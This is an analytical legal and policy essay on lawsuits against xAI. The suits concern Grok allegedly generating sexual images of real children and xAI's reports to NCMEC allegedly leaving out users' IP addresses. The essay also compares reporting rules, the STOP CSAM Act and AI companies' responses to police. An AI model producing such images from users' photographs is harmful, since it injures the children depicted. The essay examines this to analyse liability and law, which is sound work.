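Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It is usually a technology company's first defence, but it would give xAI little protection over the missing address. In the Twitter case, the court reasoned that a duty to tell NCMEC about known CSAM does not require a company to monitor or remove anything. Giving police an IP address doesn't require monitoring or removal either. In *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230*, Goldman counts the Twitter decision among the rulings that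 are weakening the statute.

Section 230 matters more for the claims about the images. The boys in the Twitter case lost their claim that the company had possessed and distributed CSAM, because the video came from someone else. But a company has no immunity for content it is responsible for creating or developing, even "in part", so Section 230 does not protect xAI from claims over Grok's images if they are partly xAI's own work.

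The Lieff Cabraser complaint calls a generated image "the model's own creation". It explains that the model refines visual static into a picture step by step, and that the user controls none of those steps after typing the request. The Tennessee plaintiffs add that the photographs were legal until the AI altered them. The same is true of the snapshot of Jane Doe 4. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Annika Martin, said in a statement quoted in Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* (2026) that without xAI the content "could never, and would never, have existed".

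xAI could reply that the user supplied both the photograph and the idea. It takes that position in its lawsuit against Terry Harwood, which Stanciuc says is understood to be the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. The Ninth Circuit has also protected neutral tools that people misuse, including Twitter's search and hashtags. But those tools helped people to find posts that already existed, whereas Grok allegedly made a new picture. Even if the user was the main author, the words "in part" leave room for xAI to be another.

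Two decisions about fraudulent advertisements on Meta's services suggest how judges may divide these cases.

| Case | What the plaintiffs focused on | Section 230 ruling in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Bouck v. Meta* | Meta's generative AI allegedly helped to write the ads | Did not justify dismissal |
| *Suddeth v. Meta* | Meta's algorithms spread the ads | Protected Meta |

*AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judge in *Bouck* found a factual dispute over whether Meta's AI tools had materially contributed to ads for a stock fraud. The law firm Finnegan points out that the *Suddeth* plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped create the ads. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, think platforms could lose their protection for AI-generated ads if other courts follow *Bouck*. Grok allegedly did more than polish a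 scammer's text, so the reasoning in *Bouck* should apply more strongly to Grok.

The *Bouck* plaintiffs got past Section 230, but the judge later dismissed their case because federal securities law overrode their claims, according to Goldman (2026) in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*.

Who made the images also affects the trafficking claim. The Twitter plaintiffs lost their trafficking claim because Section 230 applied, and its trafficking exception required them to show that Twitter itself had committed the crime. Deliberately ignoring the crime and earning ordinary advertising revenue were not enough. If Section 230 does not cover Grok's images, Jane Doe 4 could rely on the easier standard that xAI "should have known". She would still have to convince a judge that making and trading artificial images involves a "commercial sex act", which is doubtful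 when no such act took place.

None of the reported rulings in other Grok cases settles whether a victim can hold xAI liable for missing information. In the deepfake class action from January, the reported rulings are about procedure, including one that let the plaintiffs keep their names secret (see Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In September, another judge refused to put on hold a Minnesota law that allows fines against companies whose tools create nude images of real people, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The judge did not make a final decision on xAI's challenge to the law.

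A loss on Section 230 would hurt xAI more now than it would have a year ago. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), the court dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of a judge's decision to refuse it immunity. So unless xAI gets special permission to appeal early, it would have to continue with the case and hand over evidence to Jane Doe 4, which could include the report, xAI's logs and its correspondence with the police.

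### Which images the delay could have caused

The missing IP address cannot have led to any image the stepfather made before xAI filed its report. It could have caused harm only if he made or traded images when police with the address would already have stopped him.

The Ars Technica story *Lawsuit* dates his death to March 2026. xAI filed its report in February and police charged him two days before he died, so the investigation lasted about eight weeks at most, far less than the date of the amended complaint alone would allow. An internet provider that kept its logs for 90 days should still have had the records when police found him.

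Not all of that time counts as delay, because police would have needed some of it anyway. In the invented Ohio case described earlier, investigators with a complete report still took 57 days to get a search warrant. Police can move much faster when they think a child is in danger, but the plaintiffs still have to compare what happened with a realistic investigation.

Suppose that xAI filed the report on 10 February and police searched the home on 24 March, but that they would have searched it on 3 March if they had known the IP address. These dates are invented.

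| When he made or first traded an image | Could the missing address be to blame? |
|---|---|
| Before 10 February | No, because xAI had not filed the report |
| 10 February to 2 March | No, because police would still have been tracing him |
| 3 to 24 March | Yes, if an earlier search would have stopped him |

If the suspect made an image in January but first sent it to someone on 15 March, the delay could be to blame for the trading but not for the creation of the image. The recipient might pass it on for years, so even a short delay could do lasting harm. But if the suspect had already sent the same file to others in January, the plaintiffs would struggle to show what harm the extra copy added.

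xAI's logs should show when Grok made each image, if the company kept them. Forensic records from his devices may give dates too, although copying a file can change its date. Messages on the services where he traded would show what he sent and when. To work out when an earlier search could have happened, a court would also need the investigators' case notes, the dates of their requests to xAI, and evidence of what they did when they got no answer.

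The plaintiffs should also find out when xAI closed his account. If it did so in February, he could not have used that account to make more images, and the harm from the delay would mostly come from trading images. If he still had access in March, xAI could have stopped him without help from the police. Letting a reported user keep making images would be a more direct cause of the later images than leaving out his IP address, and a claim based on it would avoid much of the argument about what detectives might have done.

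Proving damages would be difficult even then. Jane Doe 4 learned about the images only after the search, so they could not have distressed her during the delay. She can claim for her later distress over any images made or traded during the delay, but she must separate it from her distress over thousands of earlier images. California also generally makes a negligent defendant pay only its own share of damages for emotional distress, and a jury would probably put most of the blame on the stepfather. An award for the delay alone could be small, even if the jury thought xAI had behaved very badly.

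### One investigation and a nationwide class

The lawyers want Jane Doe 4 and the other plaintiffs to represent a nationwide class against xAI. To certify a class for damages, a judge generally has to find that questions with the same answer for every class member outweigh those that differ from person to person. Whether xAI left out standard safeguards could be a shared question, unlike whether it ignored Wyoming investigators.

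Many members of the proposed class may never have been the subject of a report. For others, xAI may have included the IP address in the report, or police may have found the offender through a friend. That allegedly happened in Tennessee, where Jane Doe 1 alerted other victims before the police became involved. The court would have to examine each person's report, the investigation that followed and what the offender did in the meantime. The March complaint lists ten common questions, and none is about reports to NCMEC or requests from the police.

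If xAI's software left IP addresses out of nearly all reports for several months, one set of engineering records could prove it for everyone affected. NCMEC found that more than 90% of xAI's 2025 reports were originally inactionable, which is a reason to look for such records. Federal rules also let a judge certify a class for a single issue, and the plaintiffs requested this as a fallback in March. The court could then decide for the whole class whether xAI's reporting was reckless and leave causation and damages to individual cases.

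But Jane Doe 4 might not belong to that group. xAI says it had fixed its software by 10 January 2026, before it reported her stepfather. If the lawyers defined a class by the faulty 2025 reports, she could not represent it. They would need to prove that the fault continued into February, or find a plaintiff whose case dates from 2025.

Differences between state laws are another obstacle. In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), the Ninth Circuit threw out a nationwide class partly because consumer laws varied too much between states. Rules on the duty to prevent another person's crime also vary. The Lieff Cabraser announcement describes proposed Tennessee subclasses but mentions none for Wyoming. The claims under Masha's Law avoid this problem because they are federal, but they concern the images, not the missing address.

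The plaintiffs could instead ask for an order requiring xAI to put IP addresses in its reports and answer the police promptly. This would suit a class better than damages for delay because the order would treat everyone alike. xAI would say that it already includes the addresses, and that Jane Doe 4 cannot show she is likely to need another report. If the judge refuses to certify any class, she can still pursue her own claims, and she would have the same right to seek xAI's records about her stepfather.

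## What AI companies should have to give investigators

Even if Jane Doe 4 wins her case, AI companies will remain free to leave a user's IP address out of a CyberTipline report. Congress could change that with a narrow rule requiring a company that reports a user to include the IP address and the exact time if it has them. Police would still need a warrant for the rest of the account. The main risk is that companies also report innocent people, and a mistaken report does more harm when it contains more identifying data.

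### Who wants what

People who want a legal requirement mostly support the STOP CSAM Act, a bill that would make companies report a suspect's name, email address and IP address where these are reasonably available. BillTrack50 lists 12 Senate sponsors from both parties, including Josh Hawley, Dick Durbin and Chuck Grassley. The End OSEAC Coalition, an alliance of nearly 40 groups that includes Thorn and RAINN, has urged Congress to pass it so that police can "identify more victims and stop abuse faster". Google and X Corp. also support the bill, according to *STOP CSAM Act*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. If that is right, xAI's affiliate X Corp. supports a bill that would require companies to report the information xAI allegedly left out.

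Souras (2025), NCMEC's chief legal officer, told a House subcommittee that relying on the "variable goodwill" of companies for more than two decades had not been enough. She asked for a legal requirement that reports include the name, email, address and IP address of offenders and victims, along with a copy of the reported content. NCMEC also signed the coalition's letter. Its position in *Briefly*, a page on reporting by online platforms, is softer. The page calls for "legislative incentives" to encourage companies to include details about users and victims, though it adds that NCMEC has supported federal legislation to require some of those details.

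NCMEC seems to treat a requirement as one kind of incentive, and nobody prominent appears to want incentives instead of a requirement. Relying on incentives alone might mean publishing each company's record, or giving legal immunity only to companies whose reports meet a standard.

The third position is that companies should disclose detailed information case by case, when police ask for it or serve a subpoena or court order. NCMEC attributes this view to "some online platforms and advocates for user privacy" without naming any. The privacy groups that seem most likely to hold it have mostly argued about other issues. In a letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), 22 groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), oppose the STOP CSAM Act because companies could be liable for "reckless" conduct, which the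 groups fear would push companies to abandon encryption. The letter contains no objection to IP addresses in reports.

Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and ACLU's *Civil Rights Organizations Oppose the Inclusion of a "Reckless" Standard* (2025) comes a little closer, warning that monitoring and reporting requirements will probably fall hardest on people of colour. Pfefferkorn is the clearest named defender of legal process, but the view that police should get a warrant before they see what someone typed into a chatbot concerns prompts, not IP addresses. In practice, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all demand legal process when police approach them, but send CyberTipline reports without it.

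The privacy argument is still serious. Software may flag someone by mistake, and that person gets no chance to explain before the company sends their details to the authorities. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google had flagged a San Francisco father over photographs he had taken of his young son for a doctor. Police investigated and cleared him, but Google kept his account closed. A subpoena requirement would at least make an investigator decide that a report was worth pursuing before learning who it was about.

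### Testing the positions on other companies

Amazon AI Services sent NCMEC about 1.1 million reports in 2025, and none was actionable. Amazon (2026) told Grassley that the reports came from scanning public web data before using it to train AI models. No customer had asked for an illegal image, so Amazon probably had no user's IP address to give. A law requiring companies to hand over only the information they already had would therefore have changed very little. The most useful detail would have been the web address each file came from, which Amazon later gave NCMEC for the confirmed files where it could.

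Amazon's staff reviewed the company's reports and found that 99.6% were false positives. They confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671. If each report had named a user, police would have received the details of about 250 innocent people for every real suspect.

Amazon's experience is the best evidence on the privacy side. It shows that a company can send a million reports before anyone checks whether they are right. But it is a poor guide to how often a chatbot company wrongly accuses someone, because matching files scraped from the web is a different task from flagging a person who typed a request.

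Grindr's record supports a mandate much better. The Senate Judiciary Committee published figures showing that 35% of the dating app's reports had some location information in 2024, but only 4% of about 111,000 reports did in 2025. NCMEC then gave the company a list of 501 reports from early 2026 that lacked an IP address. Grindr (2026) told Grassley that its staff had found location information for 410 of them, or 82%, so the company could have sent something useful in most of these cases but hadn't. The other 91 are a reason for a law to excuse companies that don't have the data.

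Grindr has since promised to resubmit about 54,000 more reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Many will probably arrive after internet providers' logs have expired. A duty to include the data in the first place would avoid this. But most of Grindr's users are gay or bisexual men, and a mistaken report that included a name and home address could out someone who has told nobody.

Some reports would have been inadequate even with an IP address. Police judged more than 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on to be inactionable, partly because the information "was not useful". Meta (2026) told Grassley that some of its reports had not explained why it thought a user was a child, and that police therefore could not get judicial authorisation to request records. This is a problem for the view that companies should disclose details only under legal process, because investigators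 need some of those details to get a subpoena or warrant. Wyoming's investigators may have had the same problem, if xAI sent them little more than a family photograph.

#### Pressure without a new law

In August 2026 NCMEC wrote that all eight companies Grassley had questioned had significantly improved their reporting. Congress had not changed what a report must contain, so public pressure evidently can work. When NCMEC first complained about TikTok's irrelevant reports, for example, the company would not commit to a date for fixing them. By August it had greatly reduced them and was talking with NCMEC every two weeks.

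It is less clear that this could replace a law. Grassley chairs a powerful committee, but he wrote to only eight of the just over 300 companies that send reports. Seven of the nine companies on NCMEC's list of "poor reporters" for 2025 were not among those eight. One of the seven was Invoke AI, an image-generation company that sent 2,838 reports, none with usable location information. NCMEC's praise, at least in the committee's summary, also came with few before-and-after figures, and a company that improves under scrutiny can slip back when the senator moves on.

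For years, NCMEC has tried quieter pressure by notifying companies whose reports consistently lack detail. The share of industry reports that it could not place in any jurisdiction rose from about 4% in 2021–2023 to more than 8% in 2024 and more than 10% in 2025. Amazon's reports account for roughly half of the 2025 figure, and without them the share would have been a little over 5%, an improvement on 2024, so the overall rise does not show steady failure.

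Companies respond to legal duties. In 2024 the REPORT Act added child sex trafficking to the crimes they must report. Online platforms' reports of it rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). The act changed which crimes companies report, so this is only indirect evidence of how they would respond to a rule on what reports must contain. Meta says its reports of adults enticing children online also surged, partly because of the act, and that surge made it harder for police to sort the urgent cases from the rest.

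Pfefferkorn expects fines for incomplete reports to have a similar effect. In Techdirt (2025), she quotes a platform employee who told her and a colleague that companies already report everything "for fear of missing something". A company afraid of a fine might fill in every field without checking whether the person had done anything wrong. But a mandate could also make companies more careful. NCMEC notes that companies may want a moderator or lawyer to review a report before disclosing more detail. Such a review would cost more than an automated report, but it might have spared Amazon and NCMEC a million mistakes.

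### What is different about an AI company

A social network can usually report that a user uploaded a certain file. An AI company may also know what the user asked for, which photograph he started from, how often the system refused, how he reworded the request, and what the system eventually produced. These records are unusually good evidence of intent, but they can also contain someone's private thoughts, most of which have nothing to do with a crime.

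An AI company's own model may have generated the illegal image the company is reporting. A full report is then evidence that its product failed, and a victim's lawyer could use it in a case like Jane Doe 4's. A social network that hosts such an image has some of the same conflict of interest, but the conflict is greater for the company whose model generated it. This is a good reason not to let the company decide entirely for itself what the report contains.

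AI companies are also better placed to tell whether an image shows a real child, a question that wastes a great deal of police time. Pfefferkorn reports that social platforms find it very hard to tell whether an AI-made image shows an invented child or the likeness of a real one. She adds that studying such images for longer harms moderators, and that an officer might set aside a report wrongly labelled as AI. These are strong objections to making every website label every image, but they apply much less to a company reporting its own model's output, because the company knows that the image is artificial and may still hold the photograph the user uploaded.

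If the user went through another business's app, as the Tennessee plaintiffs allege, the company that supplies the model may have only the IP address of that business's servers, not the user's. It could still tell police the name of the business and the time of the request, so that they know where to ask next. Any law should require at least that much, or companies could avoid the duty by selling access through intermediaries.

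Police may also be tempted to ask AI companies to search their logs for everyone who typed a certain phrase, rather than for what a known suspect typed. Stanford CIS (2025) raised this possibility after a warrant for ChatGPT data that concerned one specific user, and asked whether OpenAI could search all accounts for a prompt and how far back. Such a search would also identify novelists, researchers and worried parents. A rule on CyberTipline reports wouldn't require one, since the company has already identified the user who set off the alert.

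Congress still lacks basic facts about how AI companies report. Coffren (2025), an NCMEC official, told senators in December 2025 that chatbots that can sexually exploit children were a disturbing new trend, and that no law required platforms to give substantive information when they report incidents. Six months later Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, asked NCMEC which AI companies had not registered to send reports even after NCMEC contacted them. A rule about what reports must contain would not affect a company that never reports. Ossoff also asked NCMEC to define a report with a "generative AI nexus", a category it uses in its statistics.

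### A useful report, and what the STOP CSAM Act would require

NCMEC says a useful report includes the user's details and IP addresses, with port numbers, dates and times. It should also include the illegal files and enough of the conversation to show what happened. For an AI company, the equivalent would be the request that set off the alert, any photograph the user supplied, whether the system refused, and anything it produced.

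The STOP CSAM Act would require only part of this. The table follows the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved in June 2025. "Required" means the company must include the item if the company has it and it is reasonably available.

| Item | Use to investigators | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email address and account ID | Identifies the user and links reports from several companies | Required |
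| IP address and port number | Leads to an internet connection | Required |
| Date, time and time zone | Shows which customer had the address | Optional |
| Phone number | Gives another route to the user | Not on the required list |
| The user's request | Shows intent and helps to justify a warrant | Optional unless public |
| Photograph the user uploaded | May identify a real child | Optional unless it is itself public CSAM |
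| Images the model made | Show the crime itself | Optional unless public |
| Whether the CSAM is AI-made | Helps police look for the right child | Required |
| Whether the company viewed a reported file | Helps police decide if they need a warrant to open it | Required |

Surprisingly, the bill makes the timestamp optional, so it could force a company to hand over an IP address that police cannot use. Most companies would probably include the time anyway, but the bill exists because companies don't always include what police need. Adding a few words to require the timestamp would fix this.

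The bill would have solved part of the problem in Jane Doe 4's case. Had it been law in February 2026, xAI would have had to include her stepfather's IP address if it was reasonably available. But an AI company's most important evidence is usually in private sessions, and the bill counts an image as public only if every user of the service can access it, so xAI could still have left out his prompts and the images.

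A better rule would require AI companies to give investigators only the flagged request, the source photograph and the output of that request. The company's system has already examined these, so nobody would have to search the rest of the account. Police could use them to apply for a warrant if they wanted more. The rule would also limit the harm to a wrongly accused person's privacy, because police would not receive years of conversations when a company misjudged one prompt.

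#### Deadlines and penalties

The bill would give a company up to 60 days to report, though it would normally have to report sooner. That is a long time when some internet providers delete their logs after 90 days. In the Ohio example, the investigator sent her subpoena 33 days after the company filed its report. If the company had waited 60 days to report, she would have sent it on day 93, after a 90-day log had been deleted.

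It would also require companies to report "planned or imminent" crimes, which is now optional. Souras argued that this would let police step in before the abuse gets worse. The requirement would matter a great deal to chatbot companies, because they see far more messages about what people might do than a photo-sharing site does. Some of those people would be dangerous, and others would be writing fiction or describing an unwanted thought.

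A company that knowingly left out required information would face a civil penalty of $50,000 to $250,000, tripled if the omission directly harmed someone. For Grindr's 410 fixable reports, the minimum would be $20.5 million if the government could show that each omission was knowing. Only the federal government could bring such a case, and the money would go into a reserve for victims, so Jane Doe 4 could not have collected the penalty herself.

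She might have gained more from a less noticed change in the bill, which would remove a company's immunity for its reports if it "knowingly failed to comply" with the reporting law. xAI could then no longer have argued that deliberately leaving the IP address field blank was lawful and immune from suit. In effect, the bill combines a mandate with the kind of incentive NCMEC has asked for.

#### Why it has not passed

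Senators introduced the bill in May 2025, and it reached the Senate's calendar on 26 June. By November its supporters were apparently trying to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and the ACLU urged senators to block it. PolicySoup's *STOP CSAM Act of 2025* still listed it on the calendar in mid-2026, with no floor vote. The bill and its House companion will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

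The main obstacle is the part of the bill that would let victims sue companies for recklessly hosting or promoting CSAM. Under the bill, encryption cannot be an "independent basis" for liability, but critics say a court could still count it against a company alongside other evidence. The ACLU and its allies would accept liability for intentional or knowing conduct.

EFF's *STOP CSAM Only Harms Americans’ Privacy* adds that companies already face serious penalties if they know about CSAM and fail to report it. This is true, but a company can meet its current duty with a report that doesn't help police find the suspect, so those penalties don't address the complaint about IP addresses. Congress could pass the rules on report contents without settling the dispute over encryption. Pfefferkorn's objections to fines and AI labels would still apply, but the civil liberties groups' main argument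 would not.

### How AI companies answer police requests

None of this would determine how a company responds when a detective writes to it afterwards. The big AI companies have broadly similar policies for this. Google applies a single policy to all its products, presumably including its chatbot, Gemini.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP addresses and other account records | Subpoena, court order, warrant or equivalent | Valid legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant | Subpoena for basic details, including IP addresses |
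| Prompts and outputs | Warrant or equivalent | Valid legal process, with a warrant as its example | Warrant |
| Emergencies | May disclose without the usual process | May disclose to avert imminent physical harm or death | May disclose to prevent death or serious physical harm |

xAI's published rules are less specific than any of these. Anthropic, by contrast, even asks police to include the NCMEC report number with their request, if there is one. This is a small thing, but it would let an employee see at once that a detective was asking about someone the company had itself reported.

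Anthropic and Google normally tell users when the authorities request their data. This protects innocent people, but in a child abuse case it could also prompt a suspect to wipe his devices, so investigators may need a court order that forbids the company to tell him.

All of these policies concern requests from police. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic's privacy policy has also let the company volunteer conversations to police since July 2026 if it has a "good faith belief" that it should. ConductAtlas' *Data Sharing with Law Enforcement and Government Authorities* describes OpenAI's policy the same way. Both are secondary accounts of the policies, but if they are right, these companies set a stricter standard for answering police requests than for volunteering information.

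OpenAI reported that from July to December 2025 it disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 requests for account records, 62 of 75 requests for content, and only one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic reported providing data for 7 of 20 requests for account records and both requests for content. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a company was obstructive, since a request may be invalid or concern an account that doesn't exist. The figures also don't show how quickly the companies replied, which is what mattered in Wyoming.

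Meta told Grassley that it received more than 9,000 emergency requests from American authorities in 2024 and resolved them in 67 minutes on average, though "resolved" could include requests it refused.

The volume of reports is probably the strongest practical argument against relying on legal process alone. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026, but only 794 government requests for user data in total. That is about 160 reports for every request, and some of those requests must have concerned other crimes. Police clearly do not follow up most reports with a subpoena to OpenAI. If they needed one just to learn where each user was, most reports would never be investigated.

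### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 includes a duty to report child sexual exploitation content to the National Crime Agency. Ministers set the contents and deadlines of the reports by regulation, so they could require an IP address without a new act of Parliament. They also decide when the duty starts, and the text of the act does not show whether it has started.

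The act applies to search engines and to services where users can see what other users have made or shared, so it does not cover every chatbot. Ofcom, the regulator, confirmed in November 2024 that AI tools with those features are included. Grok's images on X should therefore be covered, but a private session with a chatbot that has neither feature may not be. A foreign company that already reports the same material to a body such as NCMEC generally doesn't have to report it again in Britain, so the duty would probably add little to what xAI sends now.

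Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has allowed authorities in one member state to order a provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. A prosecutor can order the release of an IP address needed to identify a suspect, while an order for content needs a judge. Companies that ignore an order risk a fine of up to 2% of their worldwide turnover.

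Lawmakers didn't write this regulation with chatbots in mind either. It covers services that let users communicate with each other, and services that store or process data for users if storage is a "defining component". A chatbot that keeps years of conversations and uploaded files might qualify, but its owner could argue that people use it to get answers and that storage is incidental. Courts have had little time to decide whether chatbots are covered.

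American police cannot use the regulation, and the STOP CSAM Act's reporting rules contain nothing like it. Congress could adopt a similar rule giving companies ten days to answer a valid subpoena in a child exploitation case and a few hours to acknowledge an emergency request, even if they refuse it. Under that rule, a company in xAI's alleged position would have had to comply or refuse within days, and investigators would have known whether to go to a judge.
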